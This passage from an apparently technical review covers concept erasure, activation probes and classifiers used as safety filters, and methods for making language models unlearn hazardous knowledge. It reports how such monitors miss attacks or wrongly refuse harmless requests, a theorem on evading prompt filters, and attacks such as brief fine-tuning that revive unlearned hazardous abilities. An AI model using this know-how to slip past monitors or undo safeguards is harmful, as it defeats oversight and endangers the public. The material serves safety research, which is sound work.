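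Their method, Obliviator, instead minimises a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It is based on finding a smooth function of the vector and a smooth function of the concept that vary together as closely as possible. On the four points, the function of the vector would be x₁x₂. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances of a series of such pairs, and with a suitable choice of functions it is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. A developer can estimate it from n labelled examples as trace(KHLH)/n², where K and L hold the similarities between the examples' vectors and between their labels, and H subtracts the averages.

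Obliviator works in rounds of two steps.

1. A small network learns to transform the vectors so that their HSIC with the concept falls. At the same time it tries to keep their HSIC with the original vectors high, as well as with the vectors from the previous round and, if the developer has them, with the labels for the task.
2. From the network's output, the method picks out the nonlinear features that vary most with what the developer wants to keep, considering only features that have zero covariance with the concept. These become the input to the next round.

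Akbari and colleagues proceed gradually because the two aims conflict, and optimising both at once tends to give a poor solution. They tested the method on the biographies, hiding gender while preserving information about 28 professions, and on two collections of tweets. For the tweets, the concept to hide was the writer's race, inferred from dialect, and the tasks were to recognise sentiment and mentions. After each round they trained several nonlinear readers and reported the result from the most accurate one.

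Earlier methods did not get close to complete erasure. After the best of them was applied to frozen BERT vectors, a reader still scored 12 percentage points above chance for mentions, 9 for sentiment and 8 for the biographies. When the researchers first fine-tuned BERT for the task, the gaps were 12, 13 and 14 points. Obliviator brought the readers close to chance in all of these settings. This is strong evidence of zero mutual information but does not prove it, because the method estimates HSIC from a finite sample and an untested reader might do better.

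The loss of task accuracy varied a great deal with the availability of task labels and the choice of encoder. With task labels, Obliviator erased race from the tweets with very little loss of accuracy. The loss was larger without them, presumably because the method couldn't identify which of the remaining information mattered for the task. GPT-2's vectors behaved much like BERT's, but those of LLaMA and DeepSeek kept more information about profession at the same level of erasure. When Obliviator used profession labels with DeepSeek's vectors, profession accuracy had fallen only a little by the time gender prediction was near chance.

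Akbari and colleagues attribute this to more capable models keeping gender and profession more separate in their representations. They call the trade-off "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies", which need not reflect a link in the real world. The comparison supports the claim that the trade-off depends on the model, since the biographies and labels were the same and the results still differed, but it does not show that separation was the reason. The models' vectors also differ in length, with 768 numbers in BERT and GPT-2, 2,048 in LLaMA and 4,096 in DeepSeek, and longer vectors may simply give an eraser more dimensions to use.

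Some of the loss came from Obliviator's method rather than from erasure itself. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) keeps HSIC for removing the concept but replaces it for preserving everything else. It trains one network to compute Z from X and another to rebuild X from Z and the concept label A. If the second network succeeds, Z must contain everything about X except what the label supplies, which is the condition for reaching the limit H(X|A). Maximising HSIC between Z and the original vectors doesn't guarantee this, because HSIC depends on the chosen similarity measure and can give more weight to some information than to the rest.

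On the biographies, the new method, which used no profession labels, kept about 74% accuracy on profession with frozen BERT vectors, while a classifier predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, near chance. Obliviator kept about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. With DeepSeek's vectors and gender accuracy at about 57%, the new method kept 76%, against 50–70% for Obliviator. A developer who had used Obliviator's results to estimate how much profession accuracy is lost by hiding gender would have overestimated the loss by 13 points or more on BERT.

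Simai and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation and that, without it, no method can erase the concept perfectly and preserve everything else. In simulations, small departures from independence caused small losses. In the biographies, the assumption is false because some professions have far more women than others.

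### When the task is associated with the concept

He and colleagues proved in November 2026 how this association limits erasure. Their hospital, which wants its X-ray vectors to reveal a collapsed lung but hide a chest tube, is one case. In general, let T be the task label and A the concept, both yes or no. Let β be the difference between the share of cases with T = 1 among those with the concept and among those without it. For the X-rays, β is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. If a linear score averages g₁ when T = 1 and g₀ when T = 0, regardless of A, then its averages with and without the concept differ by

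β(g₁ − g₀).

Erasure over the whole population makes this zero. If β is not zero, then g₁ must equal g₀, and the score carries no linear information about the task. So when task and concept are associated, a developer cannot keep a linear task signal while linearly erasing the concept both over the whole population and within each task label.

Nonlinear erasure does not avoid the conflict. He et al. prove that if Z is fully independent of A, and β is not zero, then any score that is informative about the task must also depend on A among cases with the same task label. This is compatible with zero mutual information between Z and A, which protects against recipients who see only Z. But hospitals often share diagnoses so that others can train models, and a recipient who has both Z and the diagnosis may be able to recover A even when β is zero. In the four-point example, suppose the first sign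 is the concept, the second is the diagnosis, and Z is their product. Given Z alone, both values of the concept are equally likely, but Z and the diagnosis together determine the concept.

Some inference about the tube is possible from the diagnosis alone, so no eraser can prevent it. He and colleagues therefore used a variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), that equalises the means within each diagnosis and leaves alone the difference between tube and no tube that comes from the diagnosis. It removes at most two directions instead of one, and it needs the diagnoses only for fitting. They compared the two erasers on vectors from a frozen encoder pretrained on chest X-rays. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing, and the classifiers that predicted the tube from the vectors were also given the diagnosis.

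| Reader | Unchanged | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best of both kinds | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear reader's score on the authorised task by 0.176 and the neural network's by only 0.021. Most of the diagnostic information was therefore still in the vectors, in a form that the linear reader could no longer use. TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of what the linear reader had lost without helping the best reader of the tube, but neither eraser stopped that reader from detecting the tube. The figures for the tube are less certain than those for the lung, because only 170 of the 19,237 images show a tube and no collapsed lung.

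After LEACE, readers could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. A common check would have missed this leak. Across all diagnoses, a reader with only the vectors reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achieved from the diagnosis alone, which could suggest that the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. A different eraser, proposed earlier for medical images, made the tube easier to detect. It subtracts the overall average difference between images with and without a tube, including the part that comes from the diagnosis. This created a new difference within each diagnosis, and a neural network's score for the tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the untouched vectors, depending on the encoder.

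He and colleagues used the celebrity photographs to vary the strength of the association, testing four frozen encoders on 85 pairs of facial attributes, one as the task and one as the concept, with |β| from 0 to 0.684. After LEACE, readers given the task attribute still scored 0.860 to 0.900 on the concept, depending on the encoder. TC-LEACE helped where the theorem predicts, in the third of pairs with the strongest association. There it removed about two thirds of the loss for linear readers when comparing faces with the concept to faces without it. It made almost no difference in the other pairs, and the improvement over all 85 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The conflict exists for any nonzero β, but most of these pairs had weak associations, so it often causes very little loss.

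### A fact about the world or about the encoder

Some accuracy would be lost even with a perfect encoder and a perfect eraser. Suppose Z is independent of the tube and a classifier uses Z to flag collapsed lungs. It must flag the same share of images with a tube as without one. The true share with a collapsed lung is 88% among images with a tube and 11% among the rest, so the classifier's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 77%. Only about 7% of the images show a tube, so it makes the fewest errors overall if it makes them in that group. It would still get at least 5.7% of all images wrong, nearly all of them from patients with a tube. This minimum depends only on the labels, so a better encoder could not lower it.

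Even so, the association is specific to a particular population and may not hold elsewhere. A hospital that inserts tubes less often, or photographs patients at a different stage of treatment, would have different shares and a different minimum. Akbari and colleagues deliberately changed the association in one test by drawing up to 80% of the happy tweets from one dialect group and the same share of the sad ones from the other. Task accuracy then fell faster as they erased race. They attribute this to worse estimates of HSIC from a skewed sample, but the theorem of He and colleagues implies that the skew would have reduced accuracy even with perfect estimates.

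The rest of a measured loss comes from the encoder or the eraser. Changing the encoder changed the loss on the same biographies, and so did changing the eraser while keeping the same encoder. A trade-off curve therefore gives only an upper bound on the unavoidable loss for the readers tested, and a better method may lower that bound. To show that a loss is unavoidable, a developer needs an argument from the data, like the one about the two error rates.

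That argument always concerns a specific task, but a general-purpose encoder like CLIP is used for many. Hiding violence from a dog-breed classifier can leave its accuracy almost unchanged, because violent pictures are about as likely as others to show any given breed. Even the best eraser, however, would remove much of the information a classifier needs to detect injured people in news photographs.

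## Filters that use the concept to detect it

A filter that blocks violent pictures needs the information that an eraser removes. Many safeguards therefore leave the representation unchanged and read the concept from it. Q16, which classifies pictures using CLIP's frozen vectors, can work as such a filter. For language models, a developer can have a second model check prompts and answers, or train a probe on the guarded model's activations, the internal vectors it already computes while processing text. In each case the pretrained model keeps the concept, and safety depends on what the developer does when the detector flags something.

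### How an activation monitor works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They start from prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. The language model processes each prompt, and the researchers save one vector xⱼ per token (a word or piece of a word) from a layer near the middle. The simplest probe gives a prompt of n tokens the score

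s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b.

Training fits w and b so that σ(s), the score s mapped to a value between 0 and 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained probe flags a prompt if σ(s) is above a chosen threshold.

Averaging over the whole prompt works badly when the prompt is very long, because a few harmful sentences barely change the mean. A probe that averages this way, trained on short prompts, missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. Another probe, also trained on short prompts, uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens and missed 3%.

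Monitoring an answer while the model is still writing it is also difficult because two exchanges can open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's probes against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are trained on labels for whole exchanges. If training applied the exchange's label equally to every token, the probe would learn to score the shared opening at about 50%. Training therefore weights the error at token t in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with little penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

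Such probes take almost no compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe that takes input from every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while using a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the checker would need about 8 billion.

### Probes on a DNA model

The method also works on encoders for other kinds of data. Evo 2 is a model pretrained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) froze its 7-billion-parameter version and trained probes on one layer to find genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A probe might score well just by learning which species tend to carry such genes, or how long the genes are. The researchers therefore paired each resistance gene with another gene from the same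 genome, nearly always of similar length and chemical composition, and tested the probes on genomes not used for training.

A linear probe for resistance genes reached an AUROC of 0.888, where 0.5 is random guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the sequence, reached 0.977. Some of the difference may come from training, because the linear probe learned from a label at every position and the attention probe from one label per region. A linear probe for virulence genes, which help bacteria cause disease, reached 0.833. Without retraining, the resistance probe reached 0.898 on simulated short fragments like those a sequencing machine produces.

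Results were much weaker on DNA generated by Evo 1.5, a related model, where a linear probe reached only 0.599 when predicting whether the prompt had concerned resistance. This score is a poor guide to how well probes would detect engineered genes, because the labels describe the prompts and Guntoro and colleagues had no laboratory evidence of what the generated sequences do.

### Thresholds when almost everything is harmless

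A filter's usefulness depends on how common the concept is, which does not affect its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacks follow the same curve with mean 3. The AUROC is then 0.983, slightly better than the 0.977 of the attention probe for resistance genes. Suppose also that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks.

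| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 158,600 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 22,700 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1,350 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 32 | 33% |

If π is the share of requests that are attacks, h the share of attacks that the filter flags and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then the last column is

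πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

With π at 1 in 10,000, f must fall below 1 in 10,000 before even half the alarms are real.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with this in mind, minimising a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Security questions had the lowest weight because they look like attacks and an occasional mistake on them is acceptable. The probe they selected still flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. In the example above, it would raise about 7,000 false alarms and catch 91 attacks.

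A company would not want to refuse every request a probe flags, but it can check those requests more closely. In Anthropic's system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests, so if only 100 of the million were attacks, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

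Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past Anthropic's system. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Google has put probes based on its own work into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues warn that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter.

### Whether a detector needs the concept

The success of these filters suggests an objection to the worry that encoders contain harmful concepts, because removing a concept from a representation also disables every detector that relies on finding it there. If an eraser made a model's vectors fully independent of violence, any probe on those vectors would flag the same share of violent pictures as of harmless ones, whatever its threshold.

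Detectors also improve as models grow. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models and measured their error as 1 − AUROC. For telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 on a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. It roughly followed

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, so doubling the size of the model cut the error by about 14%. The larger model also needed far fewer labels. The probe covered half the distance from guessing to its best result with about 240 labels, against 8,200 on the small model. Similar laws held for five other tasks, including the detection of harmful requests. A model that represents more of the world gives its monitor more to work with, although the same growth presumably makes it more useful to an attacker.

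The objection applies only to detectors that read the erased vectors. A developer could remove the concept from one model and keep it in a second model that does the checking, as a company already does when it runs a separate classifier on text. Using a second model costs more and may work less well than reading the first model's vectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

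A detector also only needs the model to recognise harmful material, not to produce it. If a model could recognise instructions for a weapon but not write them, a probe could still use its vectors, and an attacker would gain much less from the model. The objection therefore gives developers a reason to preserve recognition, but not the ability to produce harmful material. Developers would still need to find out whether pretraining can teach a model to recognise such material without also teaching it to produce it.

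### Models that have read less toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on web text after removing documents that an automatic classifier had scored as toxic, meaning insulting, obscene or threatening. They then fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic language. The models with the most heavily filtered pretraining text generated the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it. The model that identified it best on every test set had been pretrained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

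The strictest filter discarded 39% of the text, so part of the loss could come from training on less text. Having less text can't explain why the inverse filter helped, since that filter also removed text. The effect may be small, though. When Longpre and colleagues left out books, which were their most toxic source and made up about 7% of the text, identification fell by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%.

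In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up as much as 25% of the total. Toxic text became steadily easier to identify as the share of 4chan posts rose. Linear probes on the model with the most 4chan text were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the model trained only on clean text, and more of its components supported very accurate probes.

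Li and colleagues then tested whether toxicity is easier to suppress when a model represents it more clearly. They steered the models by shifting activations away from the toxic direction during text generation. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the error in predicting ordinary text. Lower is better for all three.

| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
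|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On ToxiGen, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage to its predictions. This advantage almost disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one gave nearly the same toxicity and did nearly the same damage to predictions. Li and colleagues also chose the 10% share of 4chan text because it did best on ToxiGen, which biases the ToxiGen comparison in its favour. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less so than the clean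 model. Training the models to prefer better-rated answers also worked better on the model with 10% 4chan, reducing ToxiGen toxicity to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two hardly differed, at 37.6 and 39.3.

A later study found the opposite. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The filtered models generalised this refusal better than an unfiltered one, so they could evidently still tell which questions were medical. Perhaps medicine is easy to recognise from its vocabulary, while toxicity often depends on tone and on who is being described. Refusing a question may also need less understanding than avoiding an insult. *The Singapore Consensus on Global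 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already noted evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes helps safety and sometimes hurts it. The toxicity findings are a good reason to test a detector after filtering the data, but they don't establish that a model must be trained on a lot of harmful material to recognise it.

### What a theorem rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models defeat every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. By their main theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a second source, about as fast as the first, whose prompts can make the model produce harmful output. Such a filter cannot tell the two sources apart, so it must flag almost the same share of prompts from each.

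The theorem depends on three assumptions.

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can set quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation, even with many computers working in parallel.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would itself need checking.
- The filter's developer can query the model during training, but the filter has no full access to the model's architecture and weights in use.

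Two variants also cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time, which roughly means that their running time stays manageable as the input grows. In both variants, the model cooperates with the malicious user.

A further theorem concerns filters on a model's outputs. For every model, there is a second model, about as fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, again if time-lock puzzles exist. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this restriction matters because a filter that could compute the standard could use it to detect the harmful outputs. The theorem therefore applies only to harm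 that is hard to recognise in the output, such as a complicated business plan whose harmful effects are hard to foresee.

These theorems prove that certain models exist, but they don't estimate how often a filter on an existing model would fail. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts. The main theorem also doesn't cover activation monitors, which read the model's internals and so can use the results of its long computation without repeating it. That is a reason to prefer them to a quick check of the prompt, but it doesn't prove that they work. Ball and colleagues also conclude that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, but the existence of such models is not enough to support this broader claim.

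### When somebody else runs the model

A filter protects only if whoever runs it wants it to work. Guntoro and colleagues suggest using probes like theirs to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A company that makes DNA would run Evo 2 and the probe on its own computers, so a customer could not turn off the check, even by downloading Evo 2's public weights. Publishing the encoder here lets more companies screen orders.

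Someone who downloads a language model to get help with an attack can choose whether to run any filter. A probe is a small set of numbers separate from the model, so they can leave it out without training data or further training, and the model works exactly the same. Rathi and Radford therefore describe classifiers on inputs, outputs and activations as an option for developers who offer their models only through an API.

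Li and colleagues' results also have different implications when a model's weights are released. Adding 4chan text made the output less toxic when the model was behind a service that always steered it. Without steering, the same text raised toxicity from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, and people would download the unsteered model. A developer who publishes weights therefore needs a safeguard inside them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tries to create one by filtering the pretraining data, while fine-tuning and unlearning are attempts to build one into a model that has already learned the concept.

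## Fine-tuning and unlearning, and whether the concept comes back

Someone who downloads a model can leave out a safeguard built into its weights only if they also have the original weights. Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which changes how it answers. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from the model. The developer chooses a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep.

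Refusal training does not push a model to lose the knowledge behind an answer. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* that fine-tuning for a new task can also break the refusals, even when the new data contain nothing malicious. Unlearning would protect better if it worked, because a model that has really lost a fact cannot state it, however a user asks, and training on something else cannot bring it back.

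### How RMU and circuit breaking work

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. It has no natural stopping point and often ruins the model. Two well-known methods from 2024 act on the model's internal vectors instead.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) comes from the Center for AI Safety and its collaborators. Let h₀(x) be the vector that the original model produces for a text x at a chosen layer, and h(x) the vector from the model during unlearning. As Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KUDA*, which proposes a rival method, RMU minimises the sum of a forget term and a retain term:

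L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

E is the average over the forget set or the retain set, u is a random vector, c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The forget term pushes the vectors for forget-set texts towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The retain term keeps the vectors for retain-set texts where they were. Later layers then receive meaningless input when the text is hazardous, so the model answers badly.

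If the forget term reached zero, every hazardous text would have the same vector at that layer, and those vectors could not be used to tell the texts apart. But RMU changes the weights of only a few layers, so later layers may still contain the relevant facts and lack only the input that would retrieve them. The model also has to distinguish hazardous texts from harmless ones, since it must change the vectors of the hazardous texts and leave the others unchanged.

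Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in the same year. It uses examples of harmful output instead of a body of knowledge, and tries to disrupt the model's internal state while it is producing such output, whatever prompt led to it. Its objective is

L = a · E_harmful max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) + b · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖,

where cos(h, h₀) = h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖) is 1 if the new vector points the same way as the original and 0 if the two are at right angles. During training, a shrinks and b grows. Circuit breaking has no target like c·u. The penalty on a harmful example disappears as soon as its vector is at least 90 degrees from the original.

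A model can make each new vector perpendicular to its original without losing any information. In two dimensions, for example, it could turn every vector (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). The penalty would be zero, but rotating each new vector back by 90 degrees would recover the original exactly. Training may not arrive at this solution, but the objective permits it, so experiments are needed to determine whether either method removes anything.

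### The wrapper experiments

The suspicion that fine-tuning only covers up what a model can do owes much to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The researchers worked with small models whose abilities they knew precisely. They built some with software that translates a program directly into a network's weights, and trained others from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar.

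In Jain and colleagues' main task, a model that can count one letter learns to count another. Suppose it can count a's, and every string in the fine-tuning data has exactly two more b's than a's. The model can then get the number of b's right by counting the a's and adding 2. With this method it outputs 5 for any string with three a's, which is correct if the string has five b's but wrong if it has three. Such a model has kept its old ability f and added a small function g on top, so it computes g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper.

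Researchers found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. Deleting a few weights or neurons could make the model perform its old task again, and a linear probe could still read the old answers from its internal vectors. A few steps of further training on some of the pretraining data also revived the old ability. The researchers confirmed the pattern in language models trained on simple children's stories.

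These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, which made much smaller weight updates than pretraining, rather than methods designed to erase an ability. The wrappers also appeared where the old ability was useful for the new task, so there was little training pressure to destroy it. Unlearning might do better, because it penalises the old ability directly.

### What would count as removal

A concept has been removed only if the unlearned model relearns it about as slowly as a comparable model that never learned it. A direct test would give both models the same further training and compare how fast they learn the concept.

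Fang and colleagues use a similar comparison to define the goal of unlearning. They require the unlearned model to give the same answers as a model retrained on everything except the forget set. This is a weaker requirement, because two models can give the same answers and still differ in how fast they relearn.

A low score on a benchmark meets neither requirement. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions and answers about invented authors, then had it unlearn those about a tenth of the authors (the forget set). Pretraining had taught the model nothing about these authors, and the fine-tuning was small enough to repeat without the forget set. The table gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1, and the share of gibberish among its answers about the forgotten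 authors. NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent. DareU, Lu and colleagues' own method, rewards answers that a classifier does not trace to the forget set.

| Model | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0% |
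| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 24% |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 4% |

The retrained model does not score zero, because it makes plausible guesses that share words with the correct answers. When asked which of an author's books best reflects his father's work as a radiologist, it invented one called *The X-Ray of Shadows*. Gradient ascent reached zero by destroying the model. Training on "I don't know" came close to zero by changing the reply, but a model can give that reply and still know the answer. The right score also depends on what a model can learn from the remaining data. When Lu and colleagues added paraphrases of the forgotten material to the retain set, the retrained model scored 0.559.

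A score can also be low from the start. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.06 to 0.11 on the three target topics before unlearning, so a later score of zero was weak evidence that unlearning had worked.

DareU came closest to the retrained model on the forget set. But when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forgotten material, the DareU model relearned it faster than the retrained model did, though more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know". By the relearning criterion, DareU had removed at most some of the material.

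When the knowledge comes from pretraining, developers seldom have a retrained model for comparison unless they filter pretraining data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes a test that doesn't need one. Deeb and Roger divided the facts to forget into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing one group tells a model almost nothing about the other. For example, the year of one historical event does not reveal the year of another. They applied unlearning to both groups, fine-tuned the model on T alone, and tested it on V. If the model can answer questions about V again, the fine-tuning cannot have taught it the answers, so they must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

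With the unlearning methods of 2024, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Deeb and Roger also warned that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, like those about the invented authors, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Their test is much more informative when it recovers the facts than when it doesn't, because a failure could mean either that the facts are gone or only that a longer or better attempt would have brought them back.

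### Recovery tests and the access they need

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between suppressing behaviour, partly weakening the representation and truly forgetting, and identifies which attackers each would withstand. Suppression holds only against people who can only send ordinary prompts, while true forgetting would hold even against someone with the weights. Recovery tests also vary in how much access the tester has, so the meaning of a success depends on what the tester did.

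| What the tester does | Who could do it | What a recovery means |
|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts | Any user | The model can still produce the material without any change |
| Reads or edits activations | Anyone with the weights | The material was readable inside, or something was blocking its use |
| Fine-tunes on unrelated data | Anyone with the weights, and some customers of fine-tuning services | The material was still there, since the data could not teach it |
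| Fine-tunes on related data | The same people | The material was still there, if the data do not reveal the test answers |
| Fine-tunes on the forgotten material | The same people, if they have the material | Unclear without a model that never had it |

Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tried several of these on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Earlier work had reported that adversarial prompts were ineffective against unlearning, but they succeeded once the researchers adapted them. Fine-tuning an RMU model on only ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities, and so did removing certain directions from its activations. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model biology or hacking, so RMU must have left nearly all of that knowledge in place and interfered with its use, much as a wrapper would.

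*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) tested leading methods for removing harmful abilities against five attacks that use prompts and six that change the activations or weights. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. How well the attacks on activations or weights worked also helped predict the success of new prompt attacks, usually with a cautious estimate. Even developers who never release their weights therefore have a reason to run fine-tuning tests.

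Methods have since become much better at withstanding prompts. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) train a model to be uncertain about forgotten text by spreading its predictions across the vocabulary, and stop training on each word once the model is uncertain enough about it. They tested this on the invented authors. Prompts designed to force an answer worked on 2–3% of questions, and automatically optimised strings of text worked on at most 8% of a sample of 25. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set then cut BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, by 69% on average, compared with 61% for the closest competitor.

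That drop does not measure revival alone, because a model that had never seen the authors would also learn about them from the forget set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also ran the relearning test only once per setting. Even so, the two results together show that resistance to prompts is weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning. BLADE trains only LoRA adapters. The paper lists the ability to switch them off as a practical advantage, but anyone who receives them as a separate file can also switch them off.

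BLADE often answers questions about forgotten material with strings that are not words, whereas a model that had never seen the material would make a plausible guess. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend this by arguing that obvious nonsense misleads nobody. However, an outsider can also use the nonsense to tell where something has been suppressed.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally restore material that a model was trained to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines cases in which harmless training data, sometimes with no apparent connection to the forgotten material, cause a model to produce it again. Earlier work mostly attributed this to training data that shared a topic with the forgotten material, but the paper attributes more of the effect to sentences with a similar structure. This would help explain how an ordinary customer's data could undo a safeguard, and it suggests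 that checking the data for dangerous subjects would miss some of the data that can do so.

### Forgetting a face

Models that take both pictures and text have more places for a concept to survive, since they combine an image encoder with a language model. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 unlearning methods to a model with 3 billion parameters, which had to forget the faces of three celebrities and still recognise seven others. The table covers five of the methods. In this test, RMU updates the whole model, RAZOR and HFRU update only the image encoder, and SLUG and MMUnlearner update selected parts.

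| Method | Names forgotten faces | The same, with a hint | Says yes when asked if it is that person | Names other faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 90% | 98% | 81% |
| RMU | 46% | 79% | 77% | 41% |
| RAZOR | 6% | 15% | 93% | 40% |
| SLUG | 4% | 33% | 89% | 21% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% | 0% | 41% | 87% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4% | 99% |

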